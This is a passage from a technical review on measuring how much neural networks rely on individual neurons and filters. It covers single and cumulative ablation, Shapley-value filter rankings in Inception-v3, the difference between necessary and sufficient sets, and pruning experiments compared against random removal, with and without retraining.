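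Comparison with random directions is a weak test, however, because they aren't chosen for their relation to a class. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) propose a stricter test that compares removing a selective neuron with removing a mixture of neurons that is also selective for the same feature. If removing the mixture did more damage, that would mean the network relies more on information spread across neurons than on any one of them.

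Training also affects how concentrated the information is. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout applied to whole feature maps in its last convolutional layer, removing any single map from that layer did much less harm to the worst-affected class. But single maps in the preceding layer became more important to individual classes.

### Removing neurons cumulatively

Removing neurons one at a time may also understate how much selective neurons matter if several respond to the same class. Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively, ranking them by mutual information, KL selectivity or entropy. Entropy here measures how evenly the images split between those that activate a neuron and those that leave it silent, regardless of class. Besides their digit classifier, they used a network of the same size for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and one with four hidden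 layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons for CIFAR-10. Each curve is an average over at least 35 networks with different initial weights.

To avoid Simpson's paradox, they ranked the neurons in each layer separately. In networks with ReLU neurons, removing those with the highest mutual information or KL selectivity first then generally did more harm than random removal, and removing those with the lowest first did less. One of the exceptions was the second layer of the clothing classifier, where removing the neurons with the lowest KL selectivity first did more harm than random removal.

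The curves also distinguished idle neurons from duplicates. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing the other 180, which were idle, had a negligible effect. In the fourth layer, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring neurons to destroy classification, yet 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy, so many of them could replace one another.

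These results seem to contradict those of Morcos and colleagues, who removed neurons one at a time. Leavitt and Morcos attribute the difference to redundancy, which can hide the importance of selective neurons until all the duplicates are removed.

But the two studies also differ in other ways. Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons within layers and used fully connected networks, whereas the clearest negative correlation in the earlier study came from convolutional networks trained with batch normalisation. When Amjad and colleagues added batch normalisation, targeted removal made little difference and the link between the scores and accuracy became unclear. The link was also weak with sigmoid neurons. Removing neurons one at a time and then cumulatively from the same layers of the same networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from redundancy.

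Scores for individual neurons also miss information that only combinations of neurons carry. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two neurons and two classes, where an image belongs to one class if exactly one neuron is active and to the other class otherwise. Each neuron alone can have zero mutual information with the class, although the two together determine it. A ranking by mutual information would put both at the bottom, so these critical neurons would be removed last in the targeted curve.

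Researchers disagree about where such combinations occur. Amjad and colleagues infer from their curves that deeper layers tend to be redundant, and that the first layer of their CIFAR-10 network holds much of its information in combinations. *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* (Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia, 2022) applied an information measure to groups of neurons and found redundancy mainly in the first layer and information held in combinations mainly in the last.

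### Networks trained to be less selective

All these experiments damage a network after training, and Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object that this limits what the experiments can establish. The remaining neurons learned their weights while the removed neuron was present. A drop in accuracy after its removal shows that the trained network relies on it, but not that a network has to develop such a neuron to do the task well.

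To test the need for selectivity directly, they changed the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α · (mean selectivity)

Selectivity is averaged within each layer and then across layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of 20 with a loss of about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

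Training could lower the penalty by moving selectivity from single neurons into mixtures of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixture in each layer and found that its selectivity generally fell too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The penalty therefore reduced selectivity in most of the network instead of just moving it into mixtures.

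Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity in ResNet-50 rose sharply in the first epochs of training, then fell back in all but the last group of layers. Strongly penalizing selectivity in the other groups significantly reduced accuracy if the penalty applied from the start of training, but had little effect if it began after the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons in the early and middle layers are mostly left over from a brief phase when the network depended on them.

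The objection limits what we can infer from the gap about the capacity needed for training, but the gap still matters to an engineer with a finished network. If the bed neuron fails in a deployed network, accuracy on bedrooms falls, even if another network could have learned to recognise bedrooms without a bed neuron.

### The gap for one class and for all classes

If every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the mean of the class accuracies. For any one ranking, the overall gap is therefore the mean of the class gaps:

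G(f) = (1/C) · Σ_c G_c(f)

Ranking neurons by their importance to one class can give a large gap for that class and almost none overall. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) gives an example from a layer of 512 feature maps in a scene classifier. The intact network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the four maps most important for ski resorts reduced this to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The effect was similar for other classes, with accuracy on each class averaging 53.0% after its own 20 most important maps were removed.

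The estimate of spare capacity changes just as much. Removing the 492 least important maps for a class, 96% of the layer, lowered accuracy on that class by an average of only 3.6 points. But removing the 492 maps least important for ski resorts cut accuracy over all classes to 2.1%, because the other classes depended on those maps.

Neurons can therefore be critical for particular classes even when the overall gap is near zero or negative. An engineer whose system must recognise every class needs a separate ranking of neurons for each class, and accuracy curves for both the average and the class that loses the most accuracy.

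## Ranking filters by Shapley value in Inception-v3

Scoring neurons by removing them one at a time misses those that can compensate for each other's loss. Shapley values, a tool from game theory, give such neurons credit. Ghorbani and Zou used them to rank the filters of Inception-v3 and found that removing the top 20 of its 17,216 filters almost destroys the network's accuracy.

### Two neurons that back each other up

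Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, and needs only one of them to work. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the neurons in the set S are running, with 1 for working and 0 for failing. Then V(∅) = 0, and V({A}) = V({B}) = V({A, B}) = 1. The single-removal score of A is

V({A, B}) − V({B}) = 1 − 1 = 0

B also scores 0, although losing both neurons is fatal.

A neuron's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to performance when the neurons are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. If either of two neurons, A and B, can raise performance from 0 to 1 on its own, the one added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing. Each comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

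For n neurons, the formula is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

N is the set of all neurons, and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain neuron i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the neurons in S come before i. In the example, both fractions are ½, so A's value is ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½.

No other score has all four of these properties:

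- The values of all the neurons add up to V(N) − V(∅), the difference between the intact network and one with no neurons running.
- A neuron that never changes performance, whatever else is running, has a value of zero.
- Two neurons that are interchangeable in every set have the same value.
- If performance is the sum of two measures, such as the scores on two batches of images, a neuron's value is the sum of its values for each.

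The proof splits V into simple parts, each worth 1 when every neuron in a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. The first three properties force each part's value to be split equally among the neurons in its group, and the fourth means that a neuron's total value is the sum of its shares. In the example, V is a part for A plus a part for B minus a part for the pair, so A's value is 1 + 0 − ½ = ½.

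Gradient scores lack the first property. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, describe a tiny network that uses three of its four neurons to output the larger of two numbers without error. Its loss is at the minimum, where the gradient is zero, so activation times gradient scores all four neurons zero. Only the unused neuron has a Shapley value of zero, and the other three values add up to 50, the loss with every neuron removed.

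### Estimating the values

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires measuring performance for every subset of neurons, which Ancona and colleagues consider infeasible beyond 15 to 20 neurons. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values by sampling. In their experiment, each neuron is a whole filter, and the performance measure V is accuracy on a random batch of 128 images.

1. Put all the filters in a random order.
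2. Starting from the intact network, remove the filters one by one in that order. The drop in accuracy at each removal is one sample of that filter's contribution.
3. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, stop and count the contributions of all the remaining filters as zero. This is early truncation.
4. Update each filter's average contribution and calculate a confidence interval around it.
5. In the next random order, sample only the filters whose intervals still contain the kth-highest average, allowing for a small tolerance. Ghorbani and Zou set k to 100.
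6. Repeat until no such filters remain.

The rule in step 5 comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machines in as few plays as possible. A filter that is clearly inside or outside the top 100 needs no more samples.

Ghorbani and Zou tested how much computation the two shortcuts saved on SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters that they had trained to classify faces by gender. The bandit rule needed 8.7% as many samples as plain random sampling, and the Shapley values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988. Early truncation made the calculation about a further ten times faster. Ranking the filters of Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

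The ranking is more reliable at the top than at the bottom. The filters' Shapley values add up to roughly Inception-v3's accuracy of 0.74, so they average about 0.00004. That is less than half the algorithm's tolerance of 0.0001, so the order of the thousands of filters with values near zero is uncertain.

### Thirty chosen filters or 1,700 random ones

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut the accuracy of Inception-v3 on test images from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 cut it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference, so the gap between the two accuracy curves at f = 0.12% is about 66 percentage points.

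When Ghorbani and Zou removed filters in 100 random orders, the network broke down once about 10% of its filters were gone. Breaking it took more than 50 times as many random removals as targeted ones.

Neuron conductance, a score that averages gradients along a path, takes about as long to compute as Shapley values. Reducing accuracy to chance required removing about twice as many filters when they were ranked by conductance as when they were ranked by Shapley value.

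Other comparisons measured accuracy on a single class (carousels, zebras, police vans or dumbbells). For each class, Ghorbani and Zou set aside the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then ranked the rest by their Shapley value for that class. Removing the top 40 sharply reduced accuracy on the class and left overall accuracy intact. Ranking filters by the size of their weights or outputs, or by the effect of removing each one alone, was less effective at finding critical filters. For carousels, removing the top 10 filters by Shapley value left 20% accuracy and removing the top 20 left 8%, compared with 64% and 40% when filters were ranked by conductance.

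Each class had only 25 images for scoring and 25 for testing, so one test image changes a class's accuracy by four percentage points. The small number of scoring images may also explain part of Shapley value's advantage over single removal. A filter's single-removal score is zero if removing it alone changes none of the 25 predictions, so thousands of filters probably tie. Sampling many damaged networks breaks these ties even if no filters can compensate for the loss of others.

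The set of critical filters also depends on what V measures. In another experiment, Ghorbani and Zou looked for the filters that make Inception-v3 vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that cause a chosen wrong answer. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 74% to 67%. The filters' Shapley values for this task had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with their values for accuracy. A new attack designed for the altered network could still succeed.

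### A weak random control

Twenty filters are about 0.1% of the network, and Ghorbani and Zou found that the 100 filters with the highest Shapley values were more common in early layers. If an early layer has 32 filters, a random draw of 20 from the whole network would include any of them only about once in 27 draws. The flat start of the random curve therefore gives almost no evidence of how random failures in such a layer would affect accuracy.

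Ghorbani and Zou report no layer-matched control for Inception-v3, so critical layers could account for much of the gap. The comparison with conductance is only slight evidence against this, because conductance may have ranked filters from different layers highest.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) approximates Shapley values for the attention heads of TinyLlama, a small language model, and finds the highest values in the middle layers, so the most important parts of a network aren't always in its early layers.

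### Necessary and sufficient sets

Inception-v3's collapse without its top 20 filters shows that the network needs them as a group. It doesn't show that these filters are sufficient, or that the other 17,196 are unnecessary.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain how much the smallest set of parts that keeps a network working can differ from the smallest set whose removal breaks it. They study connections between parts of a language model, but the logic also applies to neurons. An OR group works if any one member does, while an AND group works only if every member does. The set that keeps the network working therefore needs one member of each OR group and every member of each AND group, while the set that breaks it needs every member of each OR group but only one member of each AND group. For example, a network that depends on a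 single AND group of a thousand neurons would need all thousand to work and would collapse if any one of them failed.

The random curve shows that Inception-v3 depends on far more than 20 filters. Removing a random 10% of its filters leaves all of the top 20 intact about 12% of the time. If the other filters were unnecessary, about 12 of the 100 random runs would have kept full accuracy after that removal. Ghorbani and Zou instead describe performance as completely degraded.

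Removing the lowest-ranked filters first measures the surplus more directly. Ghorbani and Zou did this with a version of SqueezeNet they had trained with dropout on half its filters. The network tolerated losing almost half its filters in this order, but removing the top 30, about 1% of the total, still ruined its performance.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) ran the test in both directions on digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons. They trained some networks with L1 or L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and others without it, then ranked the neurons by Shapley value.

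| Training | Accuracy without the top 40 | Accuracy without the bottom 160 |
|---|---|---|
| With a penalty | about chance | unchanged |
| Without a penalty | 50% | slightly lower |

In the networks with a penalty, the same 40 neurons were necessary and sufficient, so the other 80% of the layer was spare capacity. The networks without a penalty could also lose nearly 80% of their neurons with little loss of accuracy, but they withstood targeted removal much better.

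A network may also have several sufficient sets of neurons. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which searches for small working circuits in models constrained by the wiring of real nervous systems, notes that such circuits are generally not unique. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that greedy searches, which remove parts one at a time, can stop at a circuit that contains a smaller sufficient one. A curve made by removing the least important neurons first therefore gives only a lower limit on how many neurons a network can lose.

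Some recent studies test necessity and sufficiency separately. For one language task, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) first looks for connections that are sufficient for the behaviour, then removes the 20 highest-ranked ones from the full model. Removing them eliminated most of the behaviour, while removing other sets of 20 did no comparable damage. A new search after removing the circuit found no strong backup.

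### An average is not a worst case

A Shapley value averages a neuron's effect over networks in every state of damage, whereas the targeted curve is meant to show which failures do the most harm to a network that starts intact.

Suppose a network has 90% accuracy, chance is 10%, and only 13 of its neurons affect accuracy. Two neurons back each other up, and together they add 50 percentage points, which either can supply alone. Ten others add 20 points, but only if all ten are working. The last neuron adds 10 points independently. The Shapley values are 25 points for each backup, 10 for the independent neuron and 2 for each of the ten. Removing a single neuron lowers accuracy by 0 points if it is a backup, 10 if it is the independent neuron and 20 if it is one of the ten.

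| Neurons removed | Largest possible loss | Loss by Shapley ranking | Loss by single-removal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 20 |

The Shapley ranking does far better than a ranking by single removals from the second removal on. But it fails at the first removal, and it places ten single points of failure below all the other important filters. Ranking by single removals is therefore the better choice for an engineer worried about one defect.

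*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) directly targets the set of k attention heads whose removal lowers accuracy on a task the most. Inception-v3 has about 2 × 10^66 possible sets of 20 filters, too many to check, and removing some of these sets may lower accuracy more than removing the top 20 filters by Shapley value.

The estimates for Inception-v3 depend mainly on networks that are nearly intact, more than the formula suggests. Removing a random tenth of the filters brings accuracy close to chance, so further removals can't lower it much. A filter's value is therefore about a tenth of its average effect in networks that have lost between 0% and 10% of their filters. If V were based on the loss, heavily damaged networks could count for much more, because the loss can keep rising after accuracy reaches chance.

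An experimenter can also fix the number of filters to remove in advance. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) removed a random 5% of the 22,720 filters in a ResNet-50 and repeated this 100,000 times. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's output from which filters are missing, and used the coefficients as importance scores. On new random sets of the same size, the predictions correlated with the measured outputs at 0.65, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up scores from removing filters one at a time. Removing eight filters identified by the importance scores cut accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy.

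Heavier damage sometimes produces better rankings. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) scored heads by removing between 12.5% and 87.5% of them at random. With rankings made by removing more than half the heads, fewer heads were enough to account for the model's behaviour. Removing a single head usually had little effect, so these models may have backups that only heavy damage exposes.

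### Measuring pairs

A single number per neuron can't show whether the neuron has a backup. A neuron that contributes half of a network's performance independently has a Shapley value of 1/2, the same as A and B. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose measuring pairs. For neurons i and j, the interaction is

I_ij = (loss of performance without both) − (loss without i) − (loss without j)

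For A and B this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For two neurons that must both be running, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

Two studies found different results on how much such interactions matter in language models. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) removed two early blocks of neurons from GPT-2 small while the model completed a sentence with a later year. Removing one block lowered the model's preference for correct answers by 0.374, and removing the other lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) tested 184 pairs among the 30 highest-ranked neurons of Llama-3.2-3B. The interactions were noisy and didn't add up to a consistent correction, which supports ranking neurons by individual scores.

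One study measured whole blocks, while the other measured single neurons. The choice of pairs in *Perturbation Probing* also favours its conclusion. Neurons with perfect backups have almost no effect individually, so ranking by individual scores would tend to exclude them from the top 30 and therefore from the test.

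## Whether the gap survives retraining

If training resumes after the damage, the surviving neurons can learn to do what the lost ones did. Accuracy curves measured after retraining therefore show which neurons the network could learn to do without, rather than which ones it used before the damage.

Suppose the invented network loses one of its ten critical neurons. Retraining restores accuracy to 90% if an idle neuron can learn the lost neuron's function; otherwise, accuracy stays at chance.

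### What pruning experiments compare

Most experiments with retraining come from engineers who want smaller networks. They prune a network by removing neurons from the bottom of an importance ranking, and some of them also remove the same number at random for comparison. With A_least(f) for accuracy when the least important neurons go first, this comparison measures

B(f) = A_least(f) − A_random(f)

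B can differ greatly from the gap in the same network. Without retraining, the invented network has a B of 8 points and a gap of 72 points at f = 1%. At f = 50%, a random draw almost certainly includes a critical neuron, so B is 80 points and the gap is zero.

Pruning experiments still provide indirect evidence about critical neurons, because removing a random half of a network's neurons also removes about half of the critical ones. If the network is then retrained and becomes as accurate as one that lost only its lowest-ranked half, either the remaining neurons learned to perform the functions of the removed critical neurons, or the ranking failed to identify the critical neurons.

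### Random filters against chosen filters

Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, made this comparison on VGG-16, which classified about 69% of ImageNet test images correctly before pruning. They worked backwards through the convolutional layers, removing the same share of filters from each and training the network for one epoch after pruning each layer. They then trained it for 12 more epochs on a tenth of the training images. They chose the filters at random or by one of six scores. One was the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights, and the others used the filter's outputs or the gradient of the loss.

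| Filters removed from each layer | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, L1 norm | Accuracy, other five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 63.6–65.2% |
| 50% | 56.9% | 59.3% | 54.3–57.0% |
| 75% | 41.5% | 43.6% | 37.9–42.2% |

Only the L1 norm beat random removal at every level, by about two points. Retraining the half-pruned networks on all the training images shrank the differences further. Accuracy was then 67.01% with random removal, 67.59% with the L1 norm and 66.25% with the worst-performing score. In ResNet-50, random removal beat the L1 norm in all six comparisons, by less than a point.

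Every method removed the same share of filters from each layer, so random removal was a layer-matched control. The comparison therefore tests the choice of filters within layers, which most experiments in earlier sections could not isolate.

Mittal and colleagues attribute the similar results to plasticity, the network's ability to recover from damage. But their measurements before retraining suggest that weak rankings also contributed. Removing filters at random generally did no more immediate damage than removing them by score, so retraining had little difference to erase. The exception was the first four layers, where removal by L1 norm did less damage. Better rankings are possible in at least some networks. Ghorbani and Zou used Shapley values to remove almost half the filters from a version of SqueezeNet without needing to retrain it.

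An extended version of the work, *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018), examined where the recovery takes place. Retraining all layers brought accuracy to 67%. Retraining only the convolutional layers brought it to 66.23%, while retraining only the fully connected layers at the end brought it to 8%. Retraining only the pruned layer and its immediate neighbours brought it to 57.9%.

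Retraining the neighbouring layers recovered much of the accuracy but fell about nine points short. If the removed filters had been redundant in Casper and colleagues' sense, new weights in the next layer could have replaced them exactly. The network therefore seems to have relearned part of what those filters computed instead of using copies it already had.

Mittal and colleagues also pruned VGG-16 for a set of 52 ImageNet classes, ranking filters by the gradient of the loss on images of those classes. After removing half the filters and retraining on the 52 classes, they measured 79.5% accuracy with this ranking and 82.0% with random removal. Zhou and colleagues found that, without retraining, removing filters ranked as important for a class can do far more damage than removing random ones. The two results are compatible because retraining may restore the accuracy the class lost. The gradient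 alone may also be a poor ranking, since it doesn't reflect how active a filter is.

Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, also found little difference between scores, but they use "random pruning" to mean a different procedure. They randomly chose the share of filters to remove from each layer, then used a score to decide which ones. They made 100 networks this way, retrained the five most accurate for five epochs, and then retrained the best of those for longer.

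When Li and colleagues reduced ResNet-50 to about 70% of its original computation, the error rate was between 24.33% and 24.77% with all six scores they tried, compared with 23.85% for the intact network. Extending retraining from 25 to 100 epochs lowered the error by 0.75 points, more than the 0.44-point difference between the best and worst scores. The results show that the scores are about equally good, but they don't show that random choice would be as good, because Li and colleagues never chose filters at random within a layer.

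### Where random pruning did worse

Lubana and Dick (2020), in *A Gradient Flow Framework for Analyzing Network Pruning*, reached the opposite conclusion on CIFAR-100. They removed 65% of the filters from VGG-13 and MobileNet-V1 and 50% from ResNet-56, in 1, 5 or 25 rounds. Each round was one epoch of training followed by pruning. After the last round, they continued training to a total of 160 epochs.

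The table shows how many points of accuracy each pruned network had lost at the end, compared with an intact network of about 70% accuracy. "Random" scored every filter in the network at random, while "uniform" removed the same share of filters from every layer, chosen at random. "Smallest weights" removed the filters with the smallest weights across the whole network. GraSP is a score designed for pruning early in training.

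| Network | Rounds | Random | Uniform | Smallest weights | GraSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 1 | 5.71 | 5.60 | 1.73 | 3.83 |
| VGG-13 | 5 | 5.49 | 4.57 | 0.31 | 15.06 |
| VGG-13 | 25 | 4.55 | 3.19 | 1.31 | 26.79 |
| MobileNet-V1 | 1 | 6.54 | 9.71 | 1.09 | 4.31 |
| MobileNet-V1 | 5 | 6.55 | 4.66 | 0.77 | 15.35 |
| MobileNet-V1 | 25 | 5.59 | 3.56 | 1.52 | 22.61 |
| ResNet-56 | 1 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 4.09 | 3.99 |
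| ResNet-56 | 5 | 9.05 | 7.58 | 2.97 | 18.03 |
| ResNet-56 | 25 | 27.54 | 70.01 | 2.26 | 70.01 |

In VGG-13 and MobileNet-V1, random removal lowered accuracy by three to six points more than removing the filters with the smallest weights. ResNet-56 is weaker evidence. All four methods did about equally well with one round of pruning, and Lubana and Dick trace the collapse of random and uniform pruning over more rounds to rounding. Removing 50% of the filters over 25 rounds means removing 2% at a time, which is a third of a filter in a layer of 16. As a result, the narrow layers often lost no filters and the later layers lost too many.

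Several differences between the studies could explain why random removal did so much worse here than in VGG-16, but too little retraining is not one of them. Lubana and Dick trained every network for at least 135 epochs after the last removal, much longer than Mittal and colleagues did, and more retraining had narrowed the accuracy differences in VGG-16.

The share of filters removed and the number of rounds don't explain much either. Mittal and colleagues removed up to 75% of the filters in each layer, and accuracy after random removal was still within about two points of accuracy after removal by L1 norm. In VGG-13 and MobileNet-V1, the disadvantage of random removal was about as large with one round as with 25.

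The number of filters each layer lost is the most likely explanation. In Lubana and Dick's experiments, a score that ranks filters across the whole network determines both how many filters a layer loses and which ones. Random and uniform removal take roughly equal shares from every layer. The filters had also trained for only one epoch before the first removal, so they had learned little that could make one more valuable than another in the same layer. Lubana and Dick cite earlier work in which resetting a pruned network's weights before retraining rarely affected its final accuracy. They infer that scores differ mainly in the architectures they produce.

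One experiment by Mittal and colleagues suggests that the distribution of removed filters across layers has little effect in a fully trained network. They removed half of VGG-16's filters at random but took a smaller share from the narrow early layers, leaving 59 of 64 filters in the first layer and 185 of 512 in the widest ones. Accuracy after retraining was 67.58%, compared with 67.01% when every layer lost half. The distribution may matter more when the pruned network does not start from fully trained weights. An experimenter could test this by using a score to set the width of each layer and then choosing the filters within each layer at random. Lubana and Dick report no such control.

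### Removing the important parts before retraining

Testing whether the gap itself survives retraining requires removing the most important neurons first. GraSP comes close to this. It aims to speed up training by removing weights whose absence makes the gradients larger, but Lubana and Dick show that, in its plain form, it tends to prune the filters whose removal does the most harm.

The GraSP column can therefore serve as a rough targeted curve. With 25 rounds, GraSP lowered accuracy by 22 points more than random removal in VGG-13 and 17 points more in MobileNet-V1, even after 135 further epochs of training. With one round, it lowered accuracy by about two points less than random removal, perhaps because no filter had become critical after a single epoch.

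So a large gap can survive retraining, but this one may have little to do with which individual filters were removed. Over several rounds, GraSP removed far more filters from the early layers than from the later ones. Lubana and Dick conclude that this permanently damaged the early layers. If a layer has too few filters left, it stops passing on some information, and later layers can't recover that information however long they train. Removing the same number of filters from each layer at random might have done just as much damage.

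*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* also tested removing the highest-ranked neurons first. The paper uses "neuron" to mean a single weight, so each removal cuts one connection and leaves the actual neuron in place. It ranked every weight by absolute size in LeNet-5 (a small early network), ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Engineers often use this ranking for pruning because it requires no images and almost no computation.

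The paper first compared this ranking by size with a ranking by how much accuracy fell when each weight alone was set to zero. On CIFAR-10, the top tenths of the two rankings had only slightly more than 25% of their weights in common. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%, so a weight's size is a better guide to its importance than chance, but still a poor one.

The true relationship could be closer than this suggests. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, but accuracy on 6,000 test images can take only 6,001 different values, so many weights must tie. Tied weights are ranked in an arbitrary order, which pulls the overlap towards chance. The paper acknowledges this problem and describes the comparison as most reliable for small networks such as LeNet-5. Its figures for the lower tenths of the ranking are hard to interpret, because under its published formula all ten values should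 average 100%, but none is much above 25%.

Changing weights without removing them produced a much clearer difference. According to the paper's summary, altering the largest tenth of the weights lowered accuracy by 45–80 percentage points, compared with 3–7 for a random tenth. These ranges don't cover every test. Subtracting a constant from the largest weights of ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by only 16 points on Mini-ImageNet, a dataset with a hundred classes.

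The largest drops in accuracy came from multiplying or dividing the weights, which changes large weights more than small ones. Adding or subtracting a constant is a fairer test because it changes every weight by the same amount. In seven of the eight such tests, altering the largest tenth of the weights lowered accuracy by 33 to 45 points, while altering a random tenth lowered it by at most 11.

In the retraining experiment, the removed weights stayed at zero while the others trained. The two ResNets stayed near chance on CIFAR-10 after losing the largest tenth of their weights, but recovered after losing any other tenth. The paper's abstract describes a milder loss of 10–20% from removing the largest tenth. When the experimenters divided that tenth into narrower bands, only removing a band around the top 0.1% (about 11,000 weights in ResNet-18) did damage that retraining couldn't repair,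 so most of the large weights were replaceable.

The paper suggests that the failure to recover may partly reflect a loss of capacity. The networks recovered from losing equally many weights from lower in the ranking, so the number of weights lost can't be the reason, but their position could be. A common rule gives initial weights a spread proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron, so weights in a first layer with 27 inputs per neuron start out about 13 times as large as those in a late layer with 4,608. The top 0.1% could therefore include much of the first layer. If those weights are frozen at zero, little information about the image reaches the rest of the network, and retraining won't help. A layer-matched control would show whether the largest weights are themselves irreplaceable or are just concentrated in a layer the network can't do without.

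### A reversed gap in a language model

Targeted removal can also do less harm than random removal. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then removed the half of each model's neurons most strongly associated with place names and resumed training. For one model, DistilGPT2, they also tried removing a random half instead.

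They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The figures are averages over three runs.

| DistilGPT2 | Random half removed | Place-name half removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.443 | 0.434 |
| After removal | 0.219 | 0.385 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.330 | 0.454 |
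| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.453 | 0.507 |

Random removal reduced the model's score by about half, compared with about a ninth for targeted removal. The gap was −0.166 before retraining and still −0.054 after eight epochs of retraining.

The reversal doesn't mean that critical neurons were harmless to lose, because they were ranked by their responses to words, not by their importance to the task. The neurons ranked highest had the largest difference between their average output on words for places and their average output on other words. A neuron can respond strongly to place names even if the model's answers barely depend on it. The F1 score also covers all kinds of names, not just places. Ranadive and colleagues found a negative gap for class-selective feature maps in a similar way, since they ranked the maps by their responses but tested overall accuracy.

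The distribution of neurons over layers explains the greater harm from random removal better than Lo and colleagues' account does. At most 1% of the neurons most associated with place names were in the lowest of DistilGPT2's seven layers, whereas an even spread would have put 14% there. Targeted removal therefore left that layer almost intact, while random removal took about half of it, and all the later layers depend on its output. Lo and colleagues consider the greater harm unsurprising because random neurons probably don't carry coherent concepts that the task needs, but that would be a reason to expect less harm.

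The reversal also comes from a single model that was never good at the task. Removing the place-name half of DistilBERT reduced its F1 score from 0.937 to 0.034, and two epochs of retraining brought the score back to 0.915. Lo and colleagues report no random removal for this model, so the sign of its gap is unknown.

DistilBERT also shows how the remaining neurons took over the functions of the lost ones. One had responded most strongly to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus". In this model, neurons that began responding to place names tended to be those that had already responded to related words. A neuron may therefore be able to take over from a similar one even if the two aren't duplicates when the damage occurs.

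DistilGPT2's final scores were higher than the intact model's, but this isn't evidence that it had too many neurons. The intact model had trained on the task for only three epochs and might have improved just as much with eight more.

### Training a small network from scratch

If a network recovers after losing half its neurons, the other half is enough for the task. The size of the retrained network is therefore an upper limit on the capacity the task needs. Recovery from a random loss also suggests that few individual neurons are indispensable, since the loss probably removed many of the important ones. A failure to recover doesn't set a lower limit, because longer or different training might have succeeded.

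Recovery doesn't show whether the smaller network could have learned the task from scratch. Mittal and colleagues tested this by training a new VGG-16 with half the usual number of filters in every convolutional layer. It reached 61.90% accuracy, about five points less than a full-size network that they had retrained on all the images after removing half its filters at random. Inheriting trained weights raised accuracy much more than choosing which filters to keep, since the best scoring method added only 0.58 points over random selection.

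Too little capacity is an unlikely reason for the low result. Mittal and colleagues describe the small network as having the same architecture as the pruned ones, so it could represent a better solution. The match may be only approximate, because their list of pruned layers includes only 11 of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers. They also don't state how long the small network trained. The pruned network benefited from the full network's training as well as its own.

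Li and colleagues got a better result training ResNet-18 from scratch. They first trained a network whose layer widths could vary and used it to search for good widths. Then they discarded its weights, randomly initialized a network with the best widths, and trained it for 90 epochs. At about 70% of the original computation, its error rate was 31.68%, compared with 31.66% to 32.08% for networks pruned with the six scores.

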